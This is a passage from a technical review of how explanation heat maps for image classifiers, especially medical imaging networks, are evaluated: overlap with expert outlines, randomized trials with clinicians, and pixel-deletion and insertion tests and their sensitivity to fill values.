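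On CheXlocalize, Grad-CAM and class activation mapping each beat the best of the moved boxes on only two of eight findings, or three under a different overlap measure. The radiologists' outlines did so on four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison, so the test can be passed. On ChestX-ray14, another public dataset, a fixed box passed a lenient test for every enlarged heart.

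Qiu also built a map without using the network under test, by comparing each patch of an X-ray with the same patch in 1,000 other X-rays and highlighting whatever looked unusual. On ChestX-ray14, this map reached an IoU of 0.1 for 50% of the boxes, averaged across findings, compared with 48% for class activation mapping and 53% for Grad-CAM. The map could not explain the network, yet it overlapped the boxes about as well as the real attribution methods did.

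Qiu multiplied this map by the class activation map. On ChestX-ray14, the combination had a higher overlap score than either standard method, but it was the least faithful of the three when Qiu checked them by hiding patches of the X-ray.

### Testing the experts' outlines by occlusion

Overlap scores assume that the network relies on the regions that experts outline. Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues tested this assumption on eye scans in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (2021). They treated the experts' annotations as another attribution map and ran all the maps through the same occlusion test, which replaces patches with random noise, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks how fast the network's confidence falls.

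Ayhan and colleagues studied two diseases. Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and leaves many small lesions, which experts had marked on 81 photographs. In the active form of neovascular macular degeneration, fluid collects in or under the retina. An ophthalmologist had marked this fluid on cross-sectional scans, and the team analysed 52 scans that their networks had classified correctly.

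For diabetic retinopathy, hiding the lesions that experts had marked lowered the network's confidence about as fast as hiding the areas highlighted by most of the 14 attribution methods. The network clearly depended on the marked regions. But the test was crude. The patches were large and the lesions were spread widely across the retina, so hiding the areas highlighted by almost any sensible map would have covered some lesions early on.

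The results were clearer for the macular degeneration scans. At first, confidence fell about equally fast whether the researchers removed patches in the order set by the expert markings or by the attribution maps. Then the curve for the expert markings went flat relative to random removal, while the curves for the attribution maps kept falling. Some flattening was inevitable because the markings covered only a small area, and the patches outside it had no order. But the further drop with the attribution maps suggests that the networks were also using something the ophthalmologist had not marked. The maps highlighted the fovea, the central pit of the retina, which can change shape when fluid builds up. So the networks used both the fluid and a medically reasonable sign that the ophthalmologist had left out. A map that highlighted the fovea would have scored lower on overlap with the expert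 markings.

The networks also didn't use all of the marked disease, so even a faithful map couldn't match a complete set of outlines. They often detected a large pocket of fluid by its edge, so the maps left the middle empty. In diabetic retinopathy, the networks relied on small lesions and largely ignored some of the biggest haemorrhages, probably because a few small lesions were enough to tell that the eye was diseased.

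On the diabetic retinopathy photographs, SmoothGrad was one of the two methods that best matched the experts' annotations, but it came last of the 14 in the occlusion test. Guided Backpropagation did well in both tests. The occlusion result isn't conclusive, because noise patches can disturb a network regardless of what they cover.

### The cost of outlines and their use in regulation

Outlining findings takes radiologists a lot of time. In the CheXlocalize test set, the first group of radiologists marked 1,331 combinations of X-ray and finding. At a guessed two minutes each, one set of outlines would take about 44 hours, and a human benchmark requires a second set. Researchers often reduce this work. For ChestX-ray14, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing which finding to look for, so nobody can measure how much a second radiologist would have disagreed.

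Unlike a survey, though, a set of outlines can be reused in many studies. Chapagai and colleagues and Qiu both used the CheXlocalize outlines without recruiting radiologists, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) used them to test whether language models that accept images can locate disease. These outlines can't be used for a different type of scan or a finding that nobody has outlined.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, have proposed a framework for assessing explanations. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking four properties in a fixed order. The first is consistency, meaning small changes to the scan should not change the explanation much. The second is plausibility, measured by overlap with expert annotations, and the third is faithfulness, which the paper calls fidelity. Usefulness to clinicians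 comes last because testing it requires a study with medical professionals, and the earlier checks can rule out poor methods before anyone pays for one.

Lago and colleagues did not need outlines for their own demonstration because they used 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained a lesion that a computer had placed at an exactly known position. This removes loose outlines and disagreement between experts as sources of error. A low overlap between the map and the lesion can still mean either that the map is bad or that the network relies on something other than the lesion.

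Testing plausibility before faithfulness is also risky, because a faithful map of a flawed network can score badly on overlap. Lago and colleagues say developers should evaluate the two properties independently, but they also want a method to pass both tests before it goes to clinicians. Applied strictly, that rule could lead developers to reject a method because it correctly showed a network's flaws.

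The framework has no passing scores, and Lago and colleagues leave developers to justify their own for each application. For chest X-rays, a developer would have to consider that the CheXlocalize radiologists averaged no more than 0.72 on any finding.

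## Clinicians diagnosing with and without explanations

Ratings and outlines both depend on what experts think a good explanation looks like. In reply to this criticism, researchers who favour tests with clinicians propose measuring decisions instead of asking for opinions. If doctors who see heat maps diagnose more accurately than doctors who don't, the maps are useful, whatever anyone thinks of their appearance. Doshi-Velez and Kim regarded this kind of test as strong evidence.

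Few researchers test explanations by comparing how clinicians diagnose with and without them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys of explainable AI in which about 20% of evaluations involved users, and about 5% involved real users doing real tasks.

A fair trial needs two groups of clinicians who see the same predictions, one with explanations and one without. Many studies have a weaker control. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read the same scans twice, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but some of that gain may have come from seeing the scans a second time.

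### Radiologists looking for lung lesions

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran a randomized trial with 113 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist looked at 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion, and decided whether a lesion was visible in each. All the radiologists saw a neural network's score for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

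The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a radiologist's accuracy on X-rays with lesions and their accuracy on X-rays without lesions. It averaged 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map, a statistically significant gain of 4.7 points. The maps didn't slow the radiologists down, as both groups typically took about 10 seconds per X-ray.

Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Radiologists with the score alone saw a lesion in about 14 of the 43 X-rays that had none, and those with heat maps did so in about 10 (calculated from the published averages).

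The maps did not help radiologists catch the network's mistakes. Radiologists with maps followed 82.1% of its correct predictions, compared with 72.4% for those without, but they overruled 50.8% of its wrong ones, compared with 57.7%. The network's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on five X-rays, so the second difference could easily be chance. Still, the maps seem to have worked mainly by making radiologists trust the network more, and this helped because the network was right 90% of the time.

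The same researchers ran a parallel experiment with 48 Siemens factory workers who inspected circuit boards. Heat maps raised the workers' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Workers with maps overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without. One likely reason is that all the workers had a picture of a faultless board and could easily check a highlighted spot against it, while a radiologist looking at a faint shadow has no such reference.

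### Geneticists diagnosing from photographs

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether heat maps help geneticists recognise genetic syndromes that affect the shape of the face. Thirty-one geneticists looked at 18 photographs and chose between five syndromes and "unaffected". They then saw each photograph again with a network's prediction and could change their answer. For 13 of the geneticists, the second viewing also included a heat map and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

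Clinicians' accuracy rose by 5.6 points with the model's prediction alone and by 3.1 points with the explanation added, but the difference is not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect of about 11 points worse to about 6 points better, so the trial could have missed a benefit as large as the one Senoner and colleagues found.

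Sümer and colleagues chose the photographs so that the network got a third of them wrong. On that third, the geneticists' accuracy fell by about 21 points in both groups. The heat maps made the geneticists less sure of themselves when the network was wrong, but didn't make them more accurate.

One photograph showed a child with Kabuki syndrome, but the network gave a different syndrome a probability of 89.5%. Accuracy on this photograph fell further in the group with heat maps than in the group without them, even though the heat map highlighted the eyebrows, which can look distinctive in Kabuki syndrome. A geneticist who knew this could have used the map to correct the network's error, but an expert on the research team suggested that many clinicians don't know about the eyebrows.

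### Models with a deliberate bias

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps protect doctors from a bad model. Their trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the likelihood of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

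Each participant then saw predictions from standard models for three patients and from biased models for three others. Half of the participants also saw heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common at that age but unrelated to pneumonia.

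The standard models raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. Accuracy with the biased models was therefore about 2 points higher when clinicians saw the maps, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have had no effect.

This result is discouraging for anyone who sees heat maps as a safeguard. The maps highlighted the irrelevant bones, as a faithful map of such a model should, and clinicians still followed the predictions. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it means. Someone who sees colour over the ribs has to realise that the model is using bone, and then that bone density reveals age.

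### Written explanations

Two trials from 2026 tested diagnostic explanations written by language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases from a medical journal. One group worked alone. The other three each saw a different kind of output from GPT-4, now an old model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

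Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't, so the radiologists with explanations also had slightly better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the gap between the two groups shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors still found an advantage for seeing the reasoning. However, the reasoning didn't make radiologists much better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. They accepted 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning, about the same as when they saw only the diagnosis.

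In the newer trial, reported in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of presenting an explanation: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease, some with a more reliable AI and some with a less reliable one. The format affected how long the practitioners took and how much they trusted the AI, but not how accurate their diagnoses were.

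Chu and colleagues could not test whether explanations make a difference compared with a bare prediction, because every participant saw an explanation for every patient. The task was also too easy to reveal much. Average accuracy was 97.5% with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one, so a better explanation format could have improved it very little.

### Why the results conflict

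*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 34 explicitly measured effects on decisions, which the review classed as positive in 23 studies, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one.

The count probably makes explanations look better than they are. One of the positive studies is the larger survey of neurosurgeons by Jin and colleagues, which also measured how accurately the surgeons graded tumours. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with a prediction alone and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The map therefore added only 0.8 points, which was not significant. Whether the study counts as positive depends on whether explained predictions are compared with no AI or with unexplained predictions.

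The table shows how much clinicians' accuracy changed when they saw an explanation as well as the prediction. The intervals for lung lesions and genetic syndromes are calculated from the published results.

| Task | Clinicians | Change in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesions | 113 | +4.7 | 1.1 to 8.3 |
| Genetic syndromes | 31 | −2.5 | about −11 to 6 |
| Respiratory failure, standard models | 457 | +1.5 | not available |
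| Respiratory failure, biased models | 457 | +2.3 | −2.7 to 7.2 |
| Brain tumours | 35 | +0.8 | not available (not significant) |
| Radiology cases with GPT-4's reasoning | 101, in four groups | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |

Some of the conflict may be noise. A true benefit of 2 points falls within all four intervals, although there is no strong reason to expect the same benefit in such different tasks.

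The average gain in accuracy also depends heavily on how often the network is wrong. In the genetics trial, the prediction alone raised the geneticists' accuracy by 19 points when the network was right and lowered it by 21 when it was wrong. With one wrong prediction in three, the average gain was 5.6 points. If the network had been wrong only one time in ten, and the geneticists had reacted in the same way, the gain would have been about 15 points. When a trial includes few errors, clinicians can score well mostly by agreeing with the network, so testing whether they notice its errors requires a trial with many of them.

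Another difference is the standard that counts as correct. Kraft and colleagues asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings, with and without AI. The specialists did better with AI when scored against the clinical standard that the AI had learned from, but a specialist who just copied the AI would also have moved closer to that standard. It also mattered when the specialists used the AI. When they first marked a recording themselves and then used the AI to check their work, explanations improved their detection of individual events by about 30% over unexplained predictions, but the checking took extra time.

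Experiments may also exaggerate effects, because participants know that the task is about the AI. Ud Din and colleagues describe one study that put a network with Grad-CAM maps into routine use in an emergency department. The network was accurate, but the department's 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses in response to it.

### How many clinicians a trial needs

The lung lesion trial gives enough information to estimate how large such a trial should be. The following figures are this report's own calculation. The standard error of 1.8 points for the difference between two groups of about 56 radiologists implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 9.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

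n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (9.6 / d)²

For a difference of 5 points, n is about 58, so the trial needs 116 radiologists. Senoner and colleagues had almost exactly that many. For a difference of 2 points, the trial would need more than 700.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by having each radiologist read one set of X-rays with heat maps and a similar set without. If radiologists' scores on the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, about 29 radiologists would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. More X-rays with lesions would also help, because with only seven, each missed lesion lowered a radiologist's balanced accuracy by 7 points, which made the scores noisy.

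Most studies are much smaller than this. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues found a median of 10 clinicians per study and rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because of small samples.

The task takes each radiologist up to 35 minutes, so 116 radiologists would spend up to 68 hours on it in total. Recruiting them may be harder than paying them. Sümer and colleagues invited 124 geneticists and could use the answers of 31. At that rate, a researcher would have to invite over 460 specialists to get 116 usable responses. Senoner and colleagues instead hired a recruitment company, which found 122 radiologists in about a month.

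### Better decisions without faithful explanations

Even a large and well-designed trial doesn't measure faithfulness. A doctor's accuracy with AI can be written as

accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × g

where p is the share of cases the network gets right, f is the share of those that the doctor also gets right, and g is the share of the network's errors that the doctor corrects. An explanation that makes doctors more trusting will usually raise f and lower g. In the lung lesion trial, f rose by 9.7 points and g fell by 6.9. Since p was 0.9, ordinary accuracy rose by about 8 points. If the network had been right on only 30% of the X-rays and the radiologists had reacted in the same way, the same heat maps would have lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

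A faithful explanation can therefore do harm if the model is bad and the explanation is persuasive. Suppose a network mistakes an old lung scar for pneumonia. A faithful heat map highlights the scar, and a doctor who had correctly ruled out pneumonia may take the highlight as evidence of it and change the diagnosis. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians accepted about half of the false diagnoses they saw, and heat maps led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation.

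An unfaithful explanation can also help, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted words and punctuation marks. Qiu's map marked unusual patches without using the network. A similar map of an X-ray might draw a doctor's attention to a lesion they would otherwise have missed.

This should concern a hospital that uses the maps to check whether the network has learned a shortcut, though it might not matter to one that only wants better diagnoses. A network that relies on a shortcut may stop working when it moves to a different scanner or a different group of patients.

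Researchers can at least check whether the content of an explanation matters. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose insulin doses with the help of an AI, and for 10 cases the researchers secretly shuffled the explanation so that it showed the wrong features as important. If shuffled explanations helped as much as real ones, clinicians would be responding to the mere presence of an explanation. But experts had confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense, so clinicians might do worse with them because they were implausible rather than because they were unfaithful.

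### Heat maps and automatic scores in a larger test

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a heat map that was unfaithful by design. They recruited 320 lay people online, at about 10 dollars an hour, to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with the network's label and its confidence. Some photographs showed everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and others showed dog breeds. A third of the photographs were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the network.

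Some participants saw only the network's label and confidence, and others also saw one kind of explanation. One group saw attribution maps from Grad-CAM, and another saw attribution maps from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence. A third group saw maps from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object in any photograph without using the network. The last group saw three similar photographs from the training data.

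| Explanation | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map that ignores the network | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The map made without the network did about as well as Grad-CAM on both sets, so a researcher could not have told from human accuracy alone which one explained the network. The results also depended on the mix of images. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial photographs and weighted the rest by how common each type is in ImageNet, heat maps improved accuracy by up to 4 points over the label and confidence alone.

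Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7%. They knew how the explanations worked, but they lacked the expertise in the photographed objects that a radiologist has in chest scans. None of them worked without an explanation, so the test can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hindered them.

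Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores predict which heat maps help people. They used three measures of how well a map matches a hand-drawn box around the object, including IoU and the hit rate. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with participants' accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. For the dog breeds and for Extremal Perturbation, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even at the highest correlation, the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

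The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because as few as two people saw some combinations of photograph and map. This made accuracy on a single photograph a noisy measure, and noise weakens correlations. The comparison also covered only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so it didn't test whether maps with high scores help people spot the network's errors. All three scores measure agreement with a human's box, so the weak correlations aren't evidence against tests that hide parts of the image and measure how the network responds.

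## Deleting pixels from photographs and the choice of fill value

Scoring a map against a box or an outline requires someone to draw one first. Deletion and insertion tests, which are forms of occlusion, avoid that work. They are the most popular automatic tests of faithfulness for image networks, and researchers mostly run them on ImageNet photographs.

### How the tests work

Suppose a network is 90% confident that a photograph shows a dog. The deletion test has five steps:

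1. Rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Overwrite the top-ranked batch of pixels with the fill value, for example black.
3. Run the network on the altered photograph and record its confidence in "dog".
4. Overwrite the next batch, run the network again, and continue until the whole picture is black.
5. Plot confidence against the share of pixels overwritten, and compute the area under the curve.

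The area is roughly the average confidence over all the altered photographs. With N batches, and with c(k) as the confidence after k of them,

deletion score = [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(N)] / N

A low score is good because it means that confidence fell early. With four batches, one map might lower the confidence to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, for a score of 0.125. Another might lower it to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, for a score of 0.425. Both deletions end with the same black picture, so the scores differ only because the pixels were deleted in a different order.

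The insertion test starts with a picture made up only of the fill value and restores the original pixels, again starting with the highest-ranked. In this test, a high score is good. If both tests use the same fill value, insertion produces the same pictures, in reverse order, as a deletion test that hides the lowest-ranked pixels first.

The idea goes back to pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 and Samek and colleagues extended to image regions a year later. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko gave the two tests their current names, deletion and insertion, in 2018. Their paper also introduced RISE, an attribution method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and credits the pixels that remain visible when the model's confidence is high. They used black as the fill value for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*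 (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still follows this convention.

Pixel-deletion tests take so little computation that they can be run on a scale no survey of clinicians could match. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) scored nine attribution methods on 50,000 photographs with three fill values. Unlike retraining, these tests also examine the same network that the attribution map is meant to explain.

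A score means little on its own. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing it with the scores of a random ranking and of the best ranking that a brute-force search can find. A map that doesn't beat the random ranking gives the researcher no information about which pixels matter.

### Eleven fill values

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, repeated the deletion test with 11 fill values. They used a ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, and applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The fill values were:

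- flat colours: black, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, and the average colour of the photograph itself
- two kinds of random noise
- the photograph's own pixels, shuffled either across the whole picture or within a small area
- two scrambled versions of the photograph, made by splitting it into waves of different frequencies and shuffling either their strengths or their positions

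The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill value, although the network and the maps stayed the same. A method could do well with one fill value and badly with another. The ranking was much steadier in the insertion test, which covered 14,000 explanations.

The choice of settings gives researchers a lot of room to make a new method look good, deliberately or not. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats this choice as an attack on the evaluation and shows that seemingly harmless changes can greatly alter the outcome across several datasets and methods. As a defence, it proposes ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

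The fill value matters more now that some researchers train attribution methods to do well on these tests. Schinagl et al. and Møller et al. each trained a network solely to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. If something other than faithfulness improves the scores, such a network can learn to exploit it. Schinagl et al. ranked whole regions during training, partly because a network that ranked single pixels could learn to exploit weaknesses in the classifier.

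### The same problem in a model with two inputs

The fill value can reverse a ranking even in a model simple enough to check by hand. Take

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂

at the point x = (0.2, 2), where the output is 2.6. If the fill value is (0, 0), hiding x₁ lowers the output by 0.6 and hiding x₂ lowers it by 2, so x₂ is more important. If the fill value is (−1, 1.5), hiding x₁ lowers the output by 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 and hiding x₂ lowers it by 0.5, so x₁ is more important.

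The gradient method ranks x₁ first because x₁ has a weight of 3 and x₂ has a weight of 1. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero ranks x₂ first because it multiplies each weight by the feature's value. The table shows the scores for both rankings, calculated from the model's output instead of confidence.

| Fill value | Feature ranked first | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
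|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₂ | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| (−1, 1.5) | x₂ | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1.5) | x₁ | −1.25 | 2.35 | 3.6 |

Integrated Gradients scores best on both tests with the first fill value, and the gradient method scores best on both with the second. In general, hiding feature i in a linear model lowers the output by wᵢ × (xᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ its original value and bᵢ its fill value. The best ranking therefore depends on the fill values as much as on the model.

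Picard and colleagues proved that, for linear models, the best ranking in a deletion test depends on how the test changes the hidden features. When the fill value is zero, methods that rank features by weight times value (wᵢ × xᵢ) get the best possible deletion score. In a linear model, these include Integrated Gradients, RISE, and hiding one feature at a time. When the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each hidden feature, the best ranking depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient method and SmoothGrad are then optimal.

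The published proof of the noise result seems to have the order backwards. The noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, which changes the output by 0.5 × wᵢ, so the output falls fastest when noise is applied first to the features with the lowest weights. The gradient method ranks the highest weights first. The main point still holds, because the best ranking depends on the features' values with zeros but not with noise.

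The rankings in the example differ because importance is measured relative to a fill value, and each fill value gives a different comparison. Distribution shift can't explain the difference, because a linear model applies the same formula to every input. Both rankings are correct. But a developer asking which of two methods is more faithful to a dog classifier rarely has a particular comparison in mind, and if a benchmark uses black, that fill value determines the comparison.

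The formula also suggests that an attribution method has an advantage when it uses the same fill value as the test. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured this advantage for Shapley values computed with several fill values. In a test that filled hidden patches from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values that used the same filling scored 0.47 (insertion minus deletion). Those that used the average colour scored 0.40, which was still better than the best score of any other method, 0.35.

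### Why insertion looks more stable

In the two-input model, insertion depends on the fill value just as deletion does, and Picard and colleagues proved that this holds for linear models in general. They therefore tried to explain why insertion rankings were so steady in their experiment.

One study measured how unfamiliar each altered picture was to the network by computing the distance between the network's internal representation of the picture and that of the closest training photograph. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from pictures that were still fairly familiar.

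The difference follows from how the tests work. Deletion starts with an intact photograph and high confidence, and a good ranking lowers confidence before much of the picture has changed. The heavily altered pictures that follow add little to the area under the confidence curve because confidence is already low. Insertion starts with pure fill, and a good ranking raises confidence while most of the picture is still fill. Much of the area therefore comes from pictures that show a few patches of dog surrounded by noise or black.

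Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mostly rewards methods that get the network out of this unfamiliar range in the fewest steps. If the same methods do this for every fill value, the ranking will be stable whether or not it reflects faithfulness. This explanation is plausible, but the 80% figure doesn't prove it, since a correct ranking could also be stable. Picard and colleagues also tested a vision transformer with nine fill values and 6,000 explanations. Its insertion rankings varied more than the ResNet50's, and its deletion rankings were just as unreliable.

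### How much the order changes in practice

Schinagl and colleagues found much less disagreement between fill values. In their tests, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.254 with black, 0.280 with the average colour and 0.323 with a blur. The other methods' scores rose too, so the order of the methods hardly changed. The order was the same for the average colour and the blur. With black, only two methods swapped places, and their scores differed by about 0.001. The rank correlation across the ten entries compared is therefore 0.99 between black and either of the other two fills.

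Scores from papers that use different fill values are not comparable. TIS, a method that removes groups of patches from a transformer's input, beat Integrated Gradients with each of the three fill values. But TIS scored worse with a blur (0.173) than Integrated Gradients did with black (0.156), so if those two scores had come from separate papers, a reader comparing them would wrongly conclude that Integrated Gradients was better.

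Møller and colleagues compared three methods using noise, black and a blur as fill values. The methods ranked in the same order with all three, but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 0.29 with noise to 0.10 with a blur.

Blücher and colleagues found that different versions of the test often ranked attribution methods differently. They built 40 versions from five fill values, four patch sizes and two networks, and used each to rank six attribution methods and a random baseline on 100 ImageNet photographs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings when the most important patches were hidden first, and 23 when the least important were hidden first.

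The results for Integrated Gradients were especially erratic. In one comparison of three methods, which filled the deleted patches with patches from other training photographs, Integrated Gradients ranked best when the most important patches were deleted first and worst when the least important were deleted first. When a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled in the patches instead, Integrated Gradients ranked worst on the first test and best on the second.

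These counts make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was, because a swap between two nearly tied methods counts as a new ranking. The studies also differ in their choice of fill values. Black, the average colour and a blur all produce smooth areas with little detail, so it's not surprising that they agree. Picard et al. and Blücher et al. included fills that differ far more, such as shuffled pixels or pieces of other photographs. A benchmark with three similar fill values may therefore give a false impression of robustness.

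Blücher and colleagues hid patches in random order and measured how much each setting changed the network's average confidence. The fill value had the largest effect, with a typical variation of 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the number of patches, 0.06 for the choice of network and 0.04 for the shape of the patches.

The pattern of the map also affects the deletion score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the fall in confidence to isolated pixels. A speckled gradient map scatters black dots over the whole photograph, while a Grad-CAM map hides one solid area. If the dots disturb the network more, the gradient map may get a better score even if it has not found the more important pixels. Similarly, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that confidence fell faster at first with Integrated Gradients than with the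 other methods, then levelled off. The review links the early fall to adversarial examples.

### Removing information and keeping the picture familiar

Picard and colleagues argue that a good fill value has to remove the information in the hidden pixels while keeping the picture similar to those the network was trained on. They measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and similarity by the distance to the closest training photograph. None of the existing fill values did well on both measures, and those that removed more information also produced pictures less like the training photographs.

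A network shown an image made up entirely of fill should not favor any class, but for most of the fill values that Picard and colleagues tried, the network confidently predicted one. In an example from Blücher and colleagues, hidden patches lead a network to predict "checkerboard".

Picard and colleagues argue that the deletion test can give a faithful map a poor score even when a generative model fills the gap with realistic content. They use the well-known example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, so the test hides the snow first. The generator fills the gap based on the rest of the photograph, which produces more snow, so the network's confidence stays high and the map scores poorly. When the test reaches the dog, the generator may replace it with snow as well, which gives the network even more of the evidence it relies on.

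In another of their examples, one map selected random pixels and the other a structured area. The generator rebuilt a picture with the same content in both cases, so both maps would get about the same deletion score.

The two groups interpret high confidence differently. When Blücher and colleagues hid random patches and filled them with a diffusion model, the network stayed confident for longer than with any other fill value. They consider this a sign of reliability because the network could still use the rest of the photograph. To Picard and colleagues, high confidence after heavy hiding suggests that the fill has not removed enough information. Both readings are possible, and confidence alone isn't enough to decide between them. If half of a photograph is hidden and the network still recognises a dog, the visible half may be sufficient, or the generator may have redrawn the dog in the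 hidden half.

### A fill value made for each network

Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate fill for each network. They search for an image that makes all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer zero, so that the final layer receives no evidence for any class. The search keeps the strengths of the image's frequencies at their average in the dataset, which makes the result look more natural, and changes only the positions of the waves (the phase, φ):

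φ* = the φ that minimises ‖ g(image with phase φ) ‖²

where g is the network up to the second-to-last layer. The test then overwrites each hidden pixel with the pixel at the same place in this image. Because the image doesn't depend on the photograph, it can't paint the snow back in.

This fill removed information more effectively than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data, but part of the improvement comes from how the researchers measured it. In the network's representation, the distance from an image with zero activations to the training data is at most its distance to the training photograph with the smallest activations. The measure of familiarity is therefore partly biased toward the low activations that the search was designed to produce.

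Another limit is that the search may not find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. The images also looked very different across the nine networks they tried, so a comparison between two networks would use a different fill for each. An image that carries no evidence as a whole may still have an effect when half of it is mixed with half a photograph. Most importantly, a better trade-off doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate. Picard and colleagues could not check this because nobody knows the correct ranking for a ResNet50.

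### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher and colleagues proposed a different repair, which keeps the ordinary fill values and changes the score. Let R be the area under the curve for a random ranking, and let D and I be a method's deletion and insertion scores with the same fill value. The method's improvement over random is R − D in the deletion test and I − R in the insertion test.

Since confidence can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, the first improvement can't exceed R and the second can't exceed 1 − R. If a harsh fill value destroys the network's confidence quickly, R might be 0.1. Even a perfect map could then beat random by only 0.1 in the deletion test, so the test would barely distinguish between good and bad methods. With a gentle fill value and an R of 0.9, insertion would have the same problem. Adding the two improvements removes R:

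(R − D) + (I − R) = I − D

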